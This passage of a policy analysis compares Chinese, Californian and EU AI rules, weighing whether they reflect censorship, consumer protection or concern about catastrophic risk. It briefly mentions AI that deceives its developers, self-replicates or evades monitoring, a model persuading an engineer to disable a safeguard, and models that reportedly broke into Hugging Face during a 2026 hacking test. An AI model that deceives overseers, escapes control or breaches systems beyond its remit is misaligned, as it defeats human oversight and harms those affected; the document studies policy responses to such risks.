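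Politics has more weight in the tests than in the list of risks. The core-values category contains 26 per cent of the risks, but 35 per cent of the questions and 64 per cent of the keywords that the standard assigns to particular categories. The developer decides how to distribute the remaining 870 questions and 7,500 keywords.

Developers must update the questions at least once a month and the keywords at least once a week. Bit Wise attributes the monthly updates to changes in what the censors forbid. A scandal or a protest can make a harmless phrase sensitive overnight, whereas the list of dangerous pathogens changes more slowly. Frequent updates would also help counter new ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, so the schedule alone is weak evidence of the motive.

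The standard also requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, which need only cover the core-values and discrimination categories. It requires another 500 that the chatbot should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model fails if it refuses more than 5 per cent of those put to it. A developer therefore has to build a chatbot that can discuss China without saying anything forbidden, because one that avoided every question about the country would fail.

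### What a model can fail and still pass

Observers can learn more from the pass marks than from the list of risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank. The model passes if at least 90 per cent of its answers are free of all 31 risks, so it can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass.

If the regulator added help with biological weapons as a thirty-second risk, with the usual minimum of 20 questions, a sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about ten of those questions. A model that gave working instructions every time would lose about one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. This kind of pass mark suits a regulator that worries about how a chatbot usually behaves and can catch the remaining bad answers with filters and monitoring staff. It is too lenient for a danger where one working answer to the wrong person could be enough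 to cause great harm.

The main test could miss a political failure too. If it included only the minimum of 50 questions on each of the three plainly political risks, a model could get all of them wrong, lose 7.5 points and still pass. But that model would probably fail the stricter refusal test, which requires it to refuse at least 95 per cent of 500 questions. At least 60 of those questions, or 12 per cent, cover the same three risks, so a model that answered them all would fail. There is no separate test for weapons.

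A tester could still put a question about weapons under one of the listed risks, such as terrorism, national security or danger to another person's health, but nothing requires developers to do so. Bit Wise also notes that the 2024 draft called for simple questions and answers, without deliberate attempts to trick the model. Someone trying to build a weapon would try to trick it.

The GB/T prefix in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. Bit Wise thought that it might become binding in practice, since developers have to show the authorities how they comply with the Interim Measures. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reports that provincial offices of the CAC often demand higher scores than the standard requires. The company advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. Officials who go beyond their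 own published minimum accept some extra demands on their time and some complaints from companies for the sake of tests that concentrate on content.

### The agency behind the rules

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC has mainly regulated online content, so its leading role in regulating generative AI suggests that content control is a motive. This evidence is weak, however, because a government worried about catastrophic risk might also use its strongest regulator.

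TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, was responsible for the text of the standard. The drafting organisations included the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute, a police research institute, Tsinghua University, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Some of these organisations employ people who could have designed tests for dangerous capabilities, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain why the 2025 standard contains no such tests.

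### A warning that appeared and disappeared

The drafters had considered extreme risks. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) had no general passage about them. The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published four months later, added a sentence to its general provisions. In it, the committee told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The committee also told them to watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

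By May 2024 the committee had turned its document into a draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). It removed the sentence and rewrote the general provisions to focus on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final standard of 2025 doesn't mention deception, self-replication or weapons either.

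| Version | Date | Passage on extreme risks | Risks in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee draft | October 2023 | No | 31 |
| Committee document | February 2024 | Yes | 31 |
| Draft national standard | May 2024 | No | 31 |
| Final national standard | April 2025 | No | 31 |

The deletion has at least three possible explanations. Chinese officials may have lost interest in catastrophic risk. The committee may have cut the general call for caution because it gave evaluators nothing to check, while the final standard gives a method of evaluation and an expected result for almost every requirement. The committee may also have moved the subject elsewhere. In September 2024 it published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discussed AI that might escape human control.

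The sentence had no test, threshold or penalty attached to it, so the government gave up little by adding or removing it. With invented numbers, suppose a state concerned about catastrophic risk would add such a sentence with probability 0.5 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.3. Suppose also that a concerned state would later drop it from a testing standard with probability 0.5 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratios are 1.67 for adding it and 0.63 for dropping it. Their product is 1.04, which raises an observer's probability that the state is concerned from 0.30 to 0.31.

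The drafters also removed two requirements, possibly because they burdened companies. The 2023 draft barred developers from building on foundation models (general models that others can adapt) unless the models were on file with the authorities, but that rule was gone by May 2024. The May 2024 draft still included a duty to assess the supply chain for chips and software, but the final standard doesn't. The sentence on extreme risks burdened nobody, so its removal can't be explained the same way. The list of 31 risks, with political content at the top, remained through every revision. Judging by what the drafters dropped and what they kept, content control was a higher priority in this document than extreme risks.

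### What "safety" hides in translation

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so English readers of these texts see whichever word the translator chose. The Chinese committee that drafted the standard gave it an English title with the word "security". CSET's translators mostly used "safety", on the grounds that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks. Bit Wise used "security". The official English version of the same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework uses "safety".

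These translation choices can hide connections between documents. In English, the Interim Measures require a "security assessment" and the standard describes a "safety assessment", but the Chinese term in both is *anquan pinggu* (安全评估). The standard exists largely to explain how to carry out the assessment that the Measures require. Someone who read only the translations could think that the Measures were about protecting the state and the standard was about preventing accidents.

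The meaning of *anquan* can also vary within a single text. Article 3 of the Interim Measures gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, and Article 6 encourages the use of chips that are *anquan* and reliable. Chips don't produce political content, so the concern there is more likely to be tampering or a foreign supplier stopping deliveries. Only the context shows whether the word refers to political security, product safety or secure supply.

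"Loss of control" is ambiguous too. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. In general use, *shikong* (失控) can mean that something no longer works according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. In the first sense, a chatbot that praised a banned party would be out of control. The proposed remedy is therefore a better guide to the concern behind a document than the name it gives the risk. Keyword filters suggest a concern with content, while an emergency switch for autonomous systems suggests something closer to what foreign researchers mean by loss of control.

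### Weapons and loss of control in Framework 2.0

The subjects missing from the standard are prominent in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which has less legal force. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre, both under the CAC, published the framework in September 2025. It covers nearly thirty risks and is not binding. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, read it as a guide to how China's AI policy advisers think.

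The framework warns of a loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while composing its answer. As one remedy, the framework proposes keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of the training material. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages. The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

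Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes. The state newspaper China Daily reported his view that the new principle of trustworthy AI should guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. This language is close to that of foreign researchers who worry about catastrophe, and it is hard to read as a euphemism for censorship.

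Some of the remedies are better diagnostic provisions than others. Removing weapons data from training is a good candidate because it does little for a government that only wants to control political speech, or for a firm that wants protection from competitors. However, a government might also adopt it from an ordinary fear of terrorism, without believing that AI could cause mass harm. One-click control is a worse candidate because a censor would like to be able to switch off every chatbot during a political crisis.

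The larger weakness is that a state gives up almost nothing by publishing recommendations, so *c* in the earlier algebra is close to zero and even a small benefit would justify publication. One such benefit could be a better reputation abroad. Both versions of the framework came with an official English translation, and the first states that it was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

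Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the main audience was domestic. The CAC released the framework during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week, where China presented a different initiative. The first framework had also led to work on domestic standards within four months. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the framework's drafters had less reason to exaggerate their worries, and the document is better evidence of what they think. It is still better evidence of the views of advisers and technical bodies than of the views of the leaders who would have to accept a burdensome restriction.

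The framework also proposes grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard. If that standard imposed heavier duties on more capable models, even those the public could not use, it would depart from the pattern of the Interim Measures. A threshold based only on the number of users would continue that pattern.

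China's binding law has since become more explicit about AI, but not about catastrophic risk. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. Any of the five motives could explain the law's article on AI, which doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. China's newer rules on human-like chatbots mainly concern consumer protection.

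### Are Chinese and foreign ideas of safety converging?

In July 2025, two months before Framework 2.0, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, warned against "imagined convergence". His targets included earlier work by Sheehan and Singer. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies had signed a pledge on AI safety, and Singer saw in it a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers about safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville replied that 10 of the 17 had contributed to the generative AI standard. He argued that when these companies promise *anquan*, they probably mean what the standard means, which puts political security first.

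He supported this with sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped write. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism or extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model suggested some but promoted official ones. Zhipu's model answered a question about Taiwan's democratisation by denying that any had taken place.

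These answers are good evidence that content control affects what Chinese chatbots say, which few people doubt, but three models and a handful of questions are too few to show how thoroughly. They aren't evidence either way about catastrophic risk. A company can train a model to avoid the subject of Uyghur culture and also test whether it helps with pathogens, and a government can want it to do both.

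Sheehan and Singer concede much of Colville's case. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change. They also think that Beijing currently gives more weight to development than to risk. But they argue that attention to extreme risks is growing alongside content control, and that China's standards bodies tend to turn these concerns into technical requirements faster than American ones do.

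The two sides therefore disagree less about the current rules than about how much weight to give a non-binding text. Colville judges what the state means by safety from the requirements a company must meet before launching a chatbot. Sheehan and Singer treat expert documents as an early indication of later requirements. For illustration, suppose an observer starts with a 0.30 probability that the state is concerned about catastrophic risk. If the observer thinks a concerned state is 1.2 times as likely as an unconcerned one to produce the framework's passages, the probability should rise to 0.34. If the observer thinks it is three times as likely, the probability should rise to 0.56. TC260's new standards can help show which ratio was better. Mandatory tests for weapons knowledge would support Sheehan and Singer's reading, while standards that repeat the 31 risks and leave the warnings in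 advisory documents would support Colville's.

Colville's argument about vocabulary is the stronger part of his case. A foreign negotiator who agrees with a Chinese counterpart on the importance of "AI safety" may have agreed on very little. His case is weaker if it implies that concern for political control excludes other fears. The framework names particular weapons and proposes removing data about them, which confusion over the meaning of *anquan* can't explain.

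### Lenient rules and industrial growth

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an article first circulated in 2024, the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that the Chinese rules are strategically lenient and offer the Chinese public little protection, whereas foreign commentators had concentrated on how restrictive the rules were. She argues that the government uses them to signal to companies and investors that it wants the industry to grow. In her view, this may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage, but it risks letting regulation lag behind the technology, which could lead to accidents or even disasters.

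The history of the Interim Measures fits her account. The April 2023 draft covered research and development as well as public services, required generated content to be true and accurate, and included fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version exempted research, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and replaced those fines with penalties under existing laws. It also extended the draft's support for innovation in algorithms and frameworks to chips and supporting software platforms. The later standard was also relaxed on accuracy, as the October 2023 draft prohibited erroneous content and the February 2024 version directed providers to reduce it.

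The leniency is uneven. Provincial officials often demand higher scores than the standard requires, and Alibaba has publicly asked for looser controls on training data. But companies run most of the tests themselves, and an anonymous technology worker cited by Bit Wise says they may be able to hide training data that breaks the rules. Chinese regulation seems to be strict about political output and more relaxed about how companies develop their models.

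Zhang's argument explains the research exemption without relying on censorship. A government that wants its companies to catch up with American ones would not regulate their laboratories' research. Such a government might still believe in catastrophic risk, but catastrophic-risk concern, as defined at the start, also includes a willingness to make sacrifices, and exempting the most capable unreleased models avoids one. The exemption is therefore stronger evidence of what China was willing to sacrifice in 2023 than of what its officials believed. It is weaker evidence of what they would sacrifice now, because the models of 2023 were much less capable.

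### Does fear of losing control link the two motives?

Content control makes it harder to infer concern about catastrophic risk from China's rules, but it could also be a sign of such concern. The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no publisher, company or religious movement can act beyond its reach, so it might be especially alarmed by AI that nobody can control. Sheehan and Singer suggest something similar when they list among the party's fears that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's".

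If this is right, the two motives are positively correlated, whereas the earlier noisy-OR calculation assumed that a censoring state was no more likely than any other to be concerned about catastrophic risk. Suppose that half of all states want to censor chatbots, and that the probability of concern is 0.42 among them and 0.18 among the rest, which keeps the average at 0.30. An observer who learns that a state wants to censor chatbots should then raise the probability of concern from 0.30 to 0.42. If the state also adopts a testing rule, and the likelihood ratio is 1.24 as before, the probability rises to 0.47. Without the correlation, it would rise only to 0.35.

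Most of this increase comes from learning that the state censors, and the rule itself adds only five points. Every foreign government already knows that China censors. An observer whose starting estimate for China reflects the party's character has already counted this evidence and can't count it again each time the CAC publishes a standard.

The argument also conflates two kinds of control. A chatbot that gives accurate answers about Taiwan means a loss of control for the party but endangers nobody's life. An AI system that obeyed the party perfectly could still be very dangerous to other countries. The fear of losing political control and the fear of catastrophe coincide for a system that would obey no human. They coincide less for the misuse of AI to make weapons, which almost every government has reason to fear, whatever its attitude to free speech.

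Fear of losing control might persuade the party either to restrict the most capable models or to build them quickly under close supervision so that no rival controls them first. The correlation between censorship and concern about catastrophic risk could even be negative if officials who trust their own methods of control believe that those methods will work on advanced AI. Britain set up an institute to test frontier models even though it has no system of political censorship, so concern clearly doesn't depend on censorship. But one country isn't enough to tell whether governments that censor are more or less likely than others to be concerned.

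A better way to test the idea would be to look for disagreements within China. If the officials who are strictest about political content also press for limits on autonomous systems, the two fears probably have a common source. If mainly scientists and technical bodies warn about loss of control, while the content regulators concentrate on keywords, the two fears are separate concerns within one government.

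### The American order on "woke AI"

Content motives also shape AI policy in the United States. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI output. A supplier that breaks the terms of its contract can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

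The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rules. It applies only to models the government buys, so companies can sell models with any political slant to everyone else. Suppliers may be able to comply by disclosing the instructions and evaluations behind their models, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. China's rules apply to every generative AI service offered to the mainland public, and regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation. Supporters of the American order would say that it aims to remove political bias rather than impose a doctrine. But someone still has to decide which answers are neutral, and a company that wants to sell one model to both public and private customers has an incentive to apply the government's standard to both.

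An observer in Beijing faces the same inference problem with the order that foreigners face with the CAC. The order shows that the administration cares about the politics of chatbots, and it contains no test for dangerous capabilities. But the administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day, called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including their possible use in cyberattacks and in developing biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. An observer who read only the order could wrongly conclude that Washington was indifferent to catastrophe.

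## Consumer protection and rules aimed at catastrophe

Observers can see signs of censorship in a rule's text, such as a list of forbidden opinions. Consumer protection is harder to tell apart from concern about catastrophic risk, because both aim to prevent harm and governments use the same instruments for both. For example, a law on addictive chatbots and a law on AI-designed pathogens can each require safety protocols, public disclosure and reports to the authorities.

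An observer who counts instruments will therefore confuse consumer protection with rules aimed at catastrophe. AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises two laws that California passed in 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports to a state office and civil penalties. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* lists safety protocols, disclosure, annual reports to a state office and civil liability. Each law has four instruments, but SB 53 concerns disasters that could kill dozens of people, while SB 243 concerns chatbots that people treat as friends or partners.

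Sorting laws by their declared concern doesn't solve the problem. Digital Policy Alert, another database, has several entries for China's rules on human-like AI services. Its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* lists consumer protection and transparency as the concerns behind one article. The database lists "Safety" as the concern behind an article on registering users, which requires companies to ask users for details such as their age and an emergency contact. An observer who searched the database for safety rules would find that article and might mistake it for a rule aimed at catastrophic risk.

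### Two California laws

The EU AI Act, which takes a product-safety approach, puts consumer duties and duties for the most advanced models in one text. California passed separate laws, which makes its motives easier to compare. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and SB 243 two weeks later. The same legislature passed both, with almost identical definitions of artificial intelligence. If California regulated AI only out of a general distrust of technology companies, the two laws should be similar. The comparison is imperfect because Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, and each had different supporters.

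The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. The legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train frontier models.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a companion chatbot to users in California | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
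| Main harms | Suicide, self-harm, mistaking a chatbot for a person, sexual material for minors | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Stage | Product in public use | Development, storage, internal use and release |
| Reports | Yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of a critical incident and normally every three months on internal use |
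| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

A start-up that builds a virtual girlfriend on a small, old model must comply with SB 243 but not SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it starts training a large enough model, even if it never sells the model. A company can fall under both laws if its companion app uses its frontier model.

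SB 53 counts a disaster as catastrophic only if the model contributes in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 243 treats the user as the person at risk, while under SB 53's weapons clause the user may be the attacker and the victims may never have used the model.

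SB 243 is meant for cases such as a chatbot encouraging 30 people to harm themselves over a year. These harms fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophe because they occur in separate incidents and too few people are hurt. If a model inside a laboratory deceives its engineers to escape monitoring, SB 53 requires a report, provided the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not arise in a test designed to provoke it. SB 243 requires nothing in that case because no user is involved.

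The two laws also require companies to report different information. Under SB 243, companies report how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts, and the state posts the data online. Under SB 53, the largest developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so a foreign observer can learn that the duty exists but not what companies report.

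Some details of wording and procedure would mislead an observer. SB 53's introductory findings mention protecting consumers, while SB 243 uses the word "consumer" only in an exemption for devices such as smart speakers. SB 53 also went through the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### Which clauses point to catastrophic risk

SB 53 contains several candidates for diagnostic provisions. Ruling out consumer protection is not enough, since another motive may still explain a clause.

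| Clause in SB 53 | Why a consumer motive would not produce it | Another motive that might |
|---|---|---|
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No consumer is using the model | A wish to learn early about new technology |
| Reports of models that deceive their developers | The company is the one deceived, and nobody need be hurt | None of the usual ones |
| Security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Theft of the model need not harm any user | Protecting domestic firms' secrets from foreign rivals |
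| Assessment of expert-level help with weapons | The victims are usually outsiders | Ordinary fear of terrorism |
| Threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | It leaves out almost every consumer injury | Sparing companies from wider duties |

The clauses on deception and internal use are the best evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. A consumer regulator might want to know whether a chatbot lies to customers, but would have little reason to ask whether an unreleased model evades its own developer's monitoring. A legislature would have reason to ask that if it thought people could lose control of an AI system before anyone sells it.

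The clause on weights is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, because a government that thought AI was harmless but valuable would also want companies to protect their models from thieves. The casualty threshold is useful evidence alongside the list of weapons and crimes, but a high threshold alone could be a favour to industry.

Other parts of SB 53 provide almost no evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. Before releasing a frontier model, every frontier developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the languages the model supports and the model's intended uses, all of which a consumer agency could have asked for. A general duty to report incidents is also weak evidence, because regulators require incident reports for products such as lifts and baby food.

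Suppose a legislature passes a law on advanced AI, and an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the legislature is concerned about catastrophe. A concerned legislature would include a general duty to report incidents with probability 0.8, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so finding the duty raises the observer's estimate to 36%. If the probabilities for the internal-use clause are 0.5 and 0.05, the ratio is 10, and finding that clause instead raises the estimate from 30% to 81%. The observer shouldn't apply another factor of 10 for the deception clause, because both clauses depend on the same definition of catastrophic risk and the drafters probably chose them together.

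These figures apply to California's legislators. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A state legislature has little choice about either limit, so neither indicates how worried California is. But because of them, a foreign government negotiating with Washington can't treat SB 53 as evidence of what the federal government believes.

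### What California was willing to give up

SB 53 is better evidence that California believes in the danger than that it is willing to make sacrifices. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes it as the weaker successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened experts who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was meant to turn their advice into law.

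The legislature weakened the bill further to satisfy its opponents. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill lost a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and the revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million. Another change made the bill stricter by lowering the casualty threshold to more than 50 people, from more than 100 in an earlier version that the committee also analysed.

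A company just above the revenue threshold would risk at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue for a single violation. Newsom praised the law for protecting communities while letting the AI industry thrive, in a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The law therefore shows that California's government takes weapons and loss of control seriously enough to demand information about them, but not that it would stop a company from building a model.

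In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply, which Wiener considers a mistake. Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident apply only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe happens. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. These high thresholds make SB 53 easy to distinguish from a consumer law, but they also let a real escape from a test environment go unreported.

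### Did large developers want the law?

A sceptical observer could argue that SB 53 looks like a safety law because large developers found it useful. They may be the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, who profit from a rule that others support on principle. The usual version of this argument, that large companies want rules their small competitors can't afford, fits SB 53 badly because most of the law's duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million. The legislature also wrote in the law's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that aren't at the frontier.

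A better version of the argument concerns competition among the large developers. According to the findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough. A developer that was already doing most of what the law required would gain if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic, which had published a framework in 2023, endorsed the bill in September 2025. OpenAI also had a framework but opposed the bill, so low compliance costs can't fully explain which side a company took.

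The rest of the record is mixed. According to a California Legislature analysis, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying weakened it. SB 53 also overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which companies could value for commercial reasons. A developer might accept one modest state law to avoid a different law in every city.

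OpenAI has since changed its position, as Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a statement in which the company asked for monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents, including breaches of another company's security. OpenAI may have learned from the hack, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation and influence a future national standard. Either way, a request in August 2026 can't explain why California passed the law in September 2025. If the legislature adopts the amendment, observers will have to ask how much of it was due to OpenAI.

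The commercial explanation somewhat weakens the diagnostic clauses as evidence of concern. If developers already assess internal use in their own frameworks, even an unconcerned legislature might copy that duty into law because nobody important would object. If the probability of its doing so is 0.15 rather than 0.05, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 3.3, and the observer's belief in concern rises from 0.30 to 0.59 instead of 0.81. But lobbying better explains why a bill passed than why it addressed weapons and loss of control. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals could have supported a law on almost any subject where it was ahead.

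### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies, led by the CAC, issued them. They cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that customer service, work assistants and scientific research are outside the rules if they involve no such interaction.

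Many of the clauses protect users from dependence. Companies must not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction through their services. They must tell every user how long they have spent on the service after every two hours of continuous use, whereas SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours and only for users known to be minors. If a user seems about to commit suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.

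The political clauses resemble those in China's rules for generative AI. Article 8 bans much the same content, and its list includes "historical nihilism" (roughly, disrespect for the party's version of history). Article 11 also requires training data to conform to socialist core values.

Article 8 has seven items. The first contains nearly all the political bans, along with bans on pornography, gambling and defamation. Four others protect users, covering self-harm, dependence, manipulation and harm to minors. Another protects state secrets and personal data, and the last is a catch-all. The security assessment focuses more on consumer protection. Companies must examine how they handle users in crisis, how long people use the service, users' ages, and how well the service protects children and the elderly. The published list has no separate item for political content.

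Providers must still comply with the generative AI rules, so most of the political bans would apply to companion apps even without the new rules. An observer should therefore give more weight to the new clauses, which mainly concern dependence and minors. China wrote a separate set of rules to protect consumers, although content control accounts for part of the text.

Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared a draft of the rules with laws in California and New York. Xin argues that the American laws let users choose their relationship with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. On this account, the political and consumer motives partly overlap. A government that wants citizens to have real families and approved values may see a virtual girlfriend as a threat to both. This overlap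 makes the two motives harder to separate, but it doesn't make either more closely related to concern about catastrophe.

### Does anything in the Chinese rules point to catastrophe?

Apart from the clauses on users and politics, the rules contain a few general duties. Companies must assess any service whose risks could affect national security or the public interest, and must restrict or suspend it if they find a major risk. Officials also plan a shared testing platform and encourage companies to use it. A government might want all of these measures whether it was worried about losing control of AI or about suicides, leaked data or a chatbot that criticises the party.

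Translation again makes some of these duties look more distinct than they are. Latham & Watkins' summary uses "security risks" in the clause on national security and "safety risks" in the clause on suspending a service. The full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), uses 安全, written with the same characters as *anquan*, in both clauses.

The rules ban manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their own rights and interests, as when a company talks lonely customers into buying virtual gifts. This ban is a more interesting candidate for a rule aimed at catastrophe, because some researchers fear that a highly persuasive AI system could manipulate people into helping it escape control. But a system that persuaded an engineer to disable a safeguard would probably fall outside the rules altogether, since work assistants are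 exempt.

The numerical triggers follow the same pattern. A company must carry out an assessment when it launches a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Nothing in the rules depends on computing power or dangerous capabilities, so they contain no provision that would be good evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

The lack of a weapons test in China's companion app rules is hardly evidence that China is unconcerned, because even a worried government would seldom put one there. The proper counterpart to those rules is SB 243, which has no weapons test either. The governor signed it two weeks after SB 53, which deals with weapons at length. An observer who compared China's companion rules with SB 53 would find a large apparent difference in concern that came only from the choice of texts.

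Judging concern about catastrophe by the strictness of a law would also mislead the observer. China requires companion services to carry out an assessment at launch, makes app stores check that they have done it, and allows officials to inspect companies and shut services down. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, contains none of these powers. An observer who ranked laws by strictness would therefore put China's rules on virtual companions above SB 53.

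### Burdens on AI companies

Consumer rules do show that a state will impose burdens on AI companies for some kind of safety. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, expected even China's draft rules to create significant new burdens for the makers of companions and chatbots. The final rules ban virtual partners for minors, which takes away a whole group of customers. The same rules encourage companies to develop services for the elderly and for children, so the government is restricting an industry that it wants to expand. SB 243 likewise exposes companies in California, the centre of the American AI industry, to lawsuits from injured users.

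China's rules on companion apps are evidence against the view that governments competing over AI will never restrain their own companies. A foreign official who held that view should give it up, or at least narrow it to the technologies that matter most in the competition, which do not include companion apps. The rules exempt scientific research and work assistants, so they do little to slow the development of frontier models. Parents may also be grateful for the rules, which would offset some of the complaints the government hears from industry.

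Observers could learn more from the burden if it fell on a leading developer's main product. SB 243 doesn't exempt large companies, and it can cover a general-purpose chatbot if people use the chatbot as a companion. If California enforced the law against such a product and the developer lost a large share of its users, observers would learn how much commercial damage the state would accept to prevent suicides. They would still have to guess how much more the state would accept to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

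## Digital sovereignty, industrial protection and the EU AI Act

The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act fall mainly on American companies, whereas California's SB 53 and China's rules for generative AI fall mainly on local companies. A government gives up less when foreigners bear the burden of its rules, and it may even gain if the burden slows its own firms' competitors. An observer looking for signs of concern about catastrophic risk in the Act therefore has to consider digital sovereignty and industrial protection as rival explanations.

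### Why the stated purpose is weak evidence

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. No treaty article deals with AI, and national security remains each member state's responsibility. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) therefore rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that its internal market works properly. A second article, on personal data, supports a few rules on police use of AI.

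This legal basis partly determined the Act's stated purpose. In the first of the recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law, lawmakers said the purpose was to improve the internal market. In the third, they warned that differing national rules on AI could split that market. They had a legal reason to write this, because in 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising on the grounds that the internal-market power did not cover such a general ban. A legislature that was very afraid of AI and one that cared only about software sales would both have put the internal market first, so the likelihood ratio for this wording is close to one.

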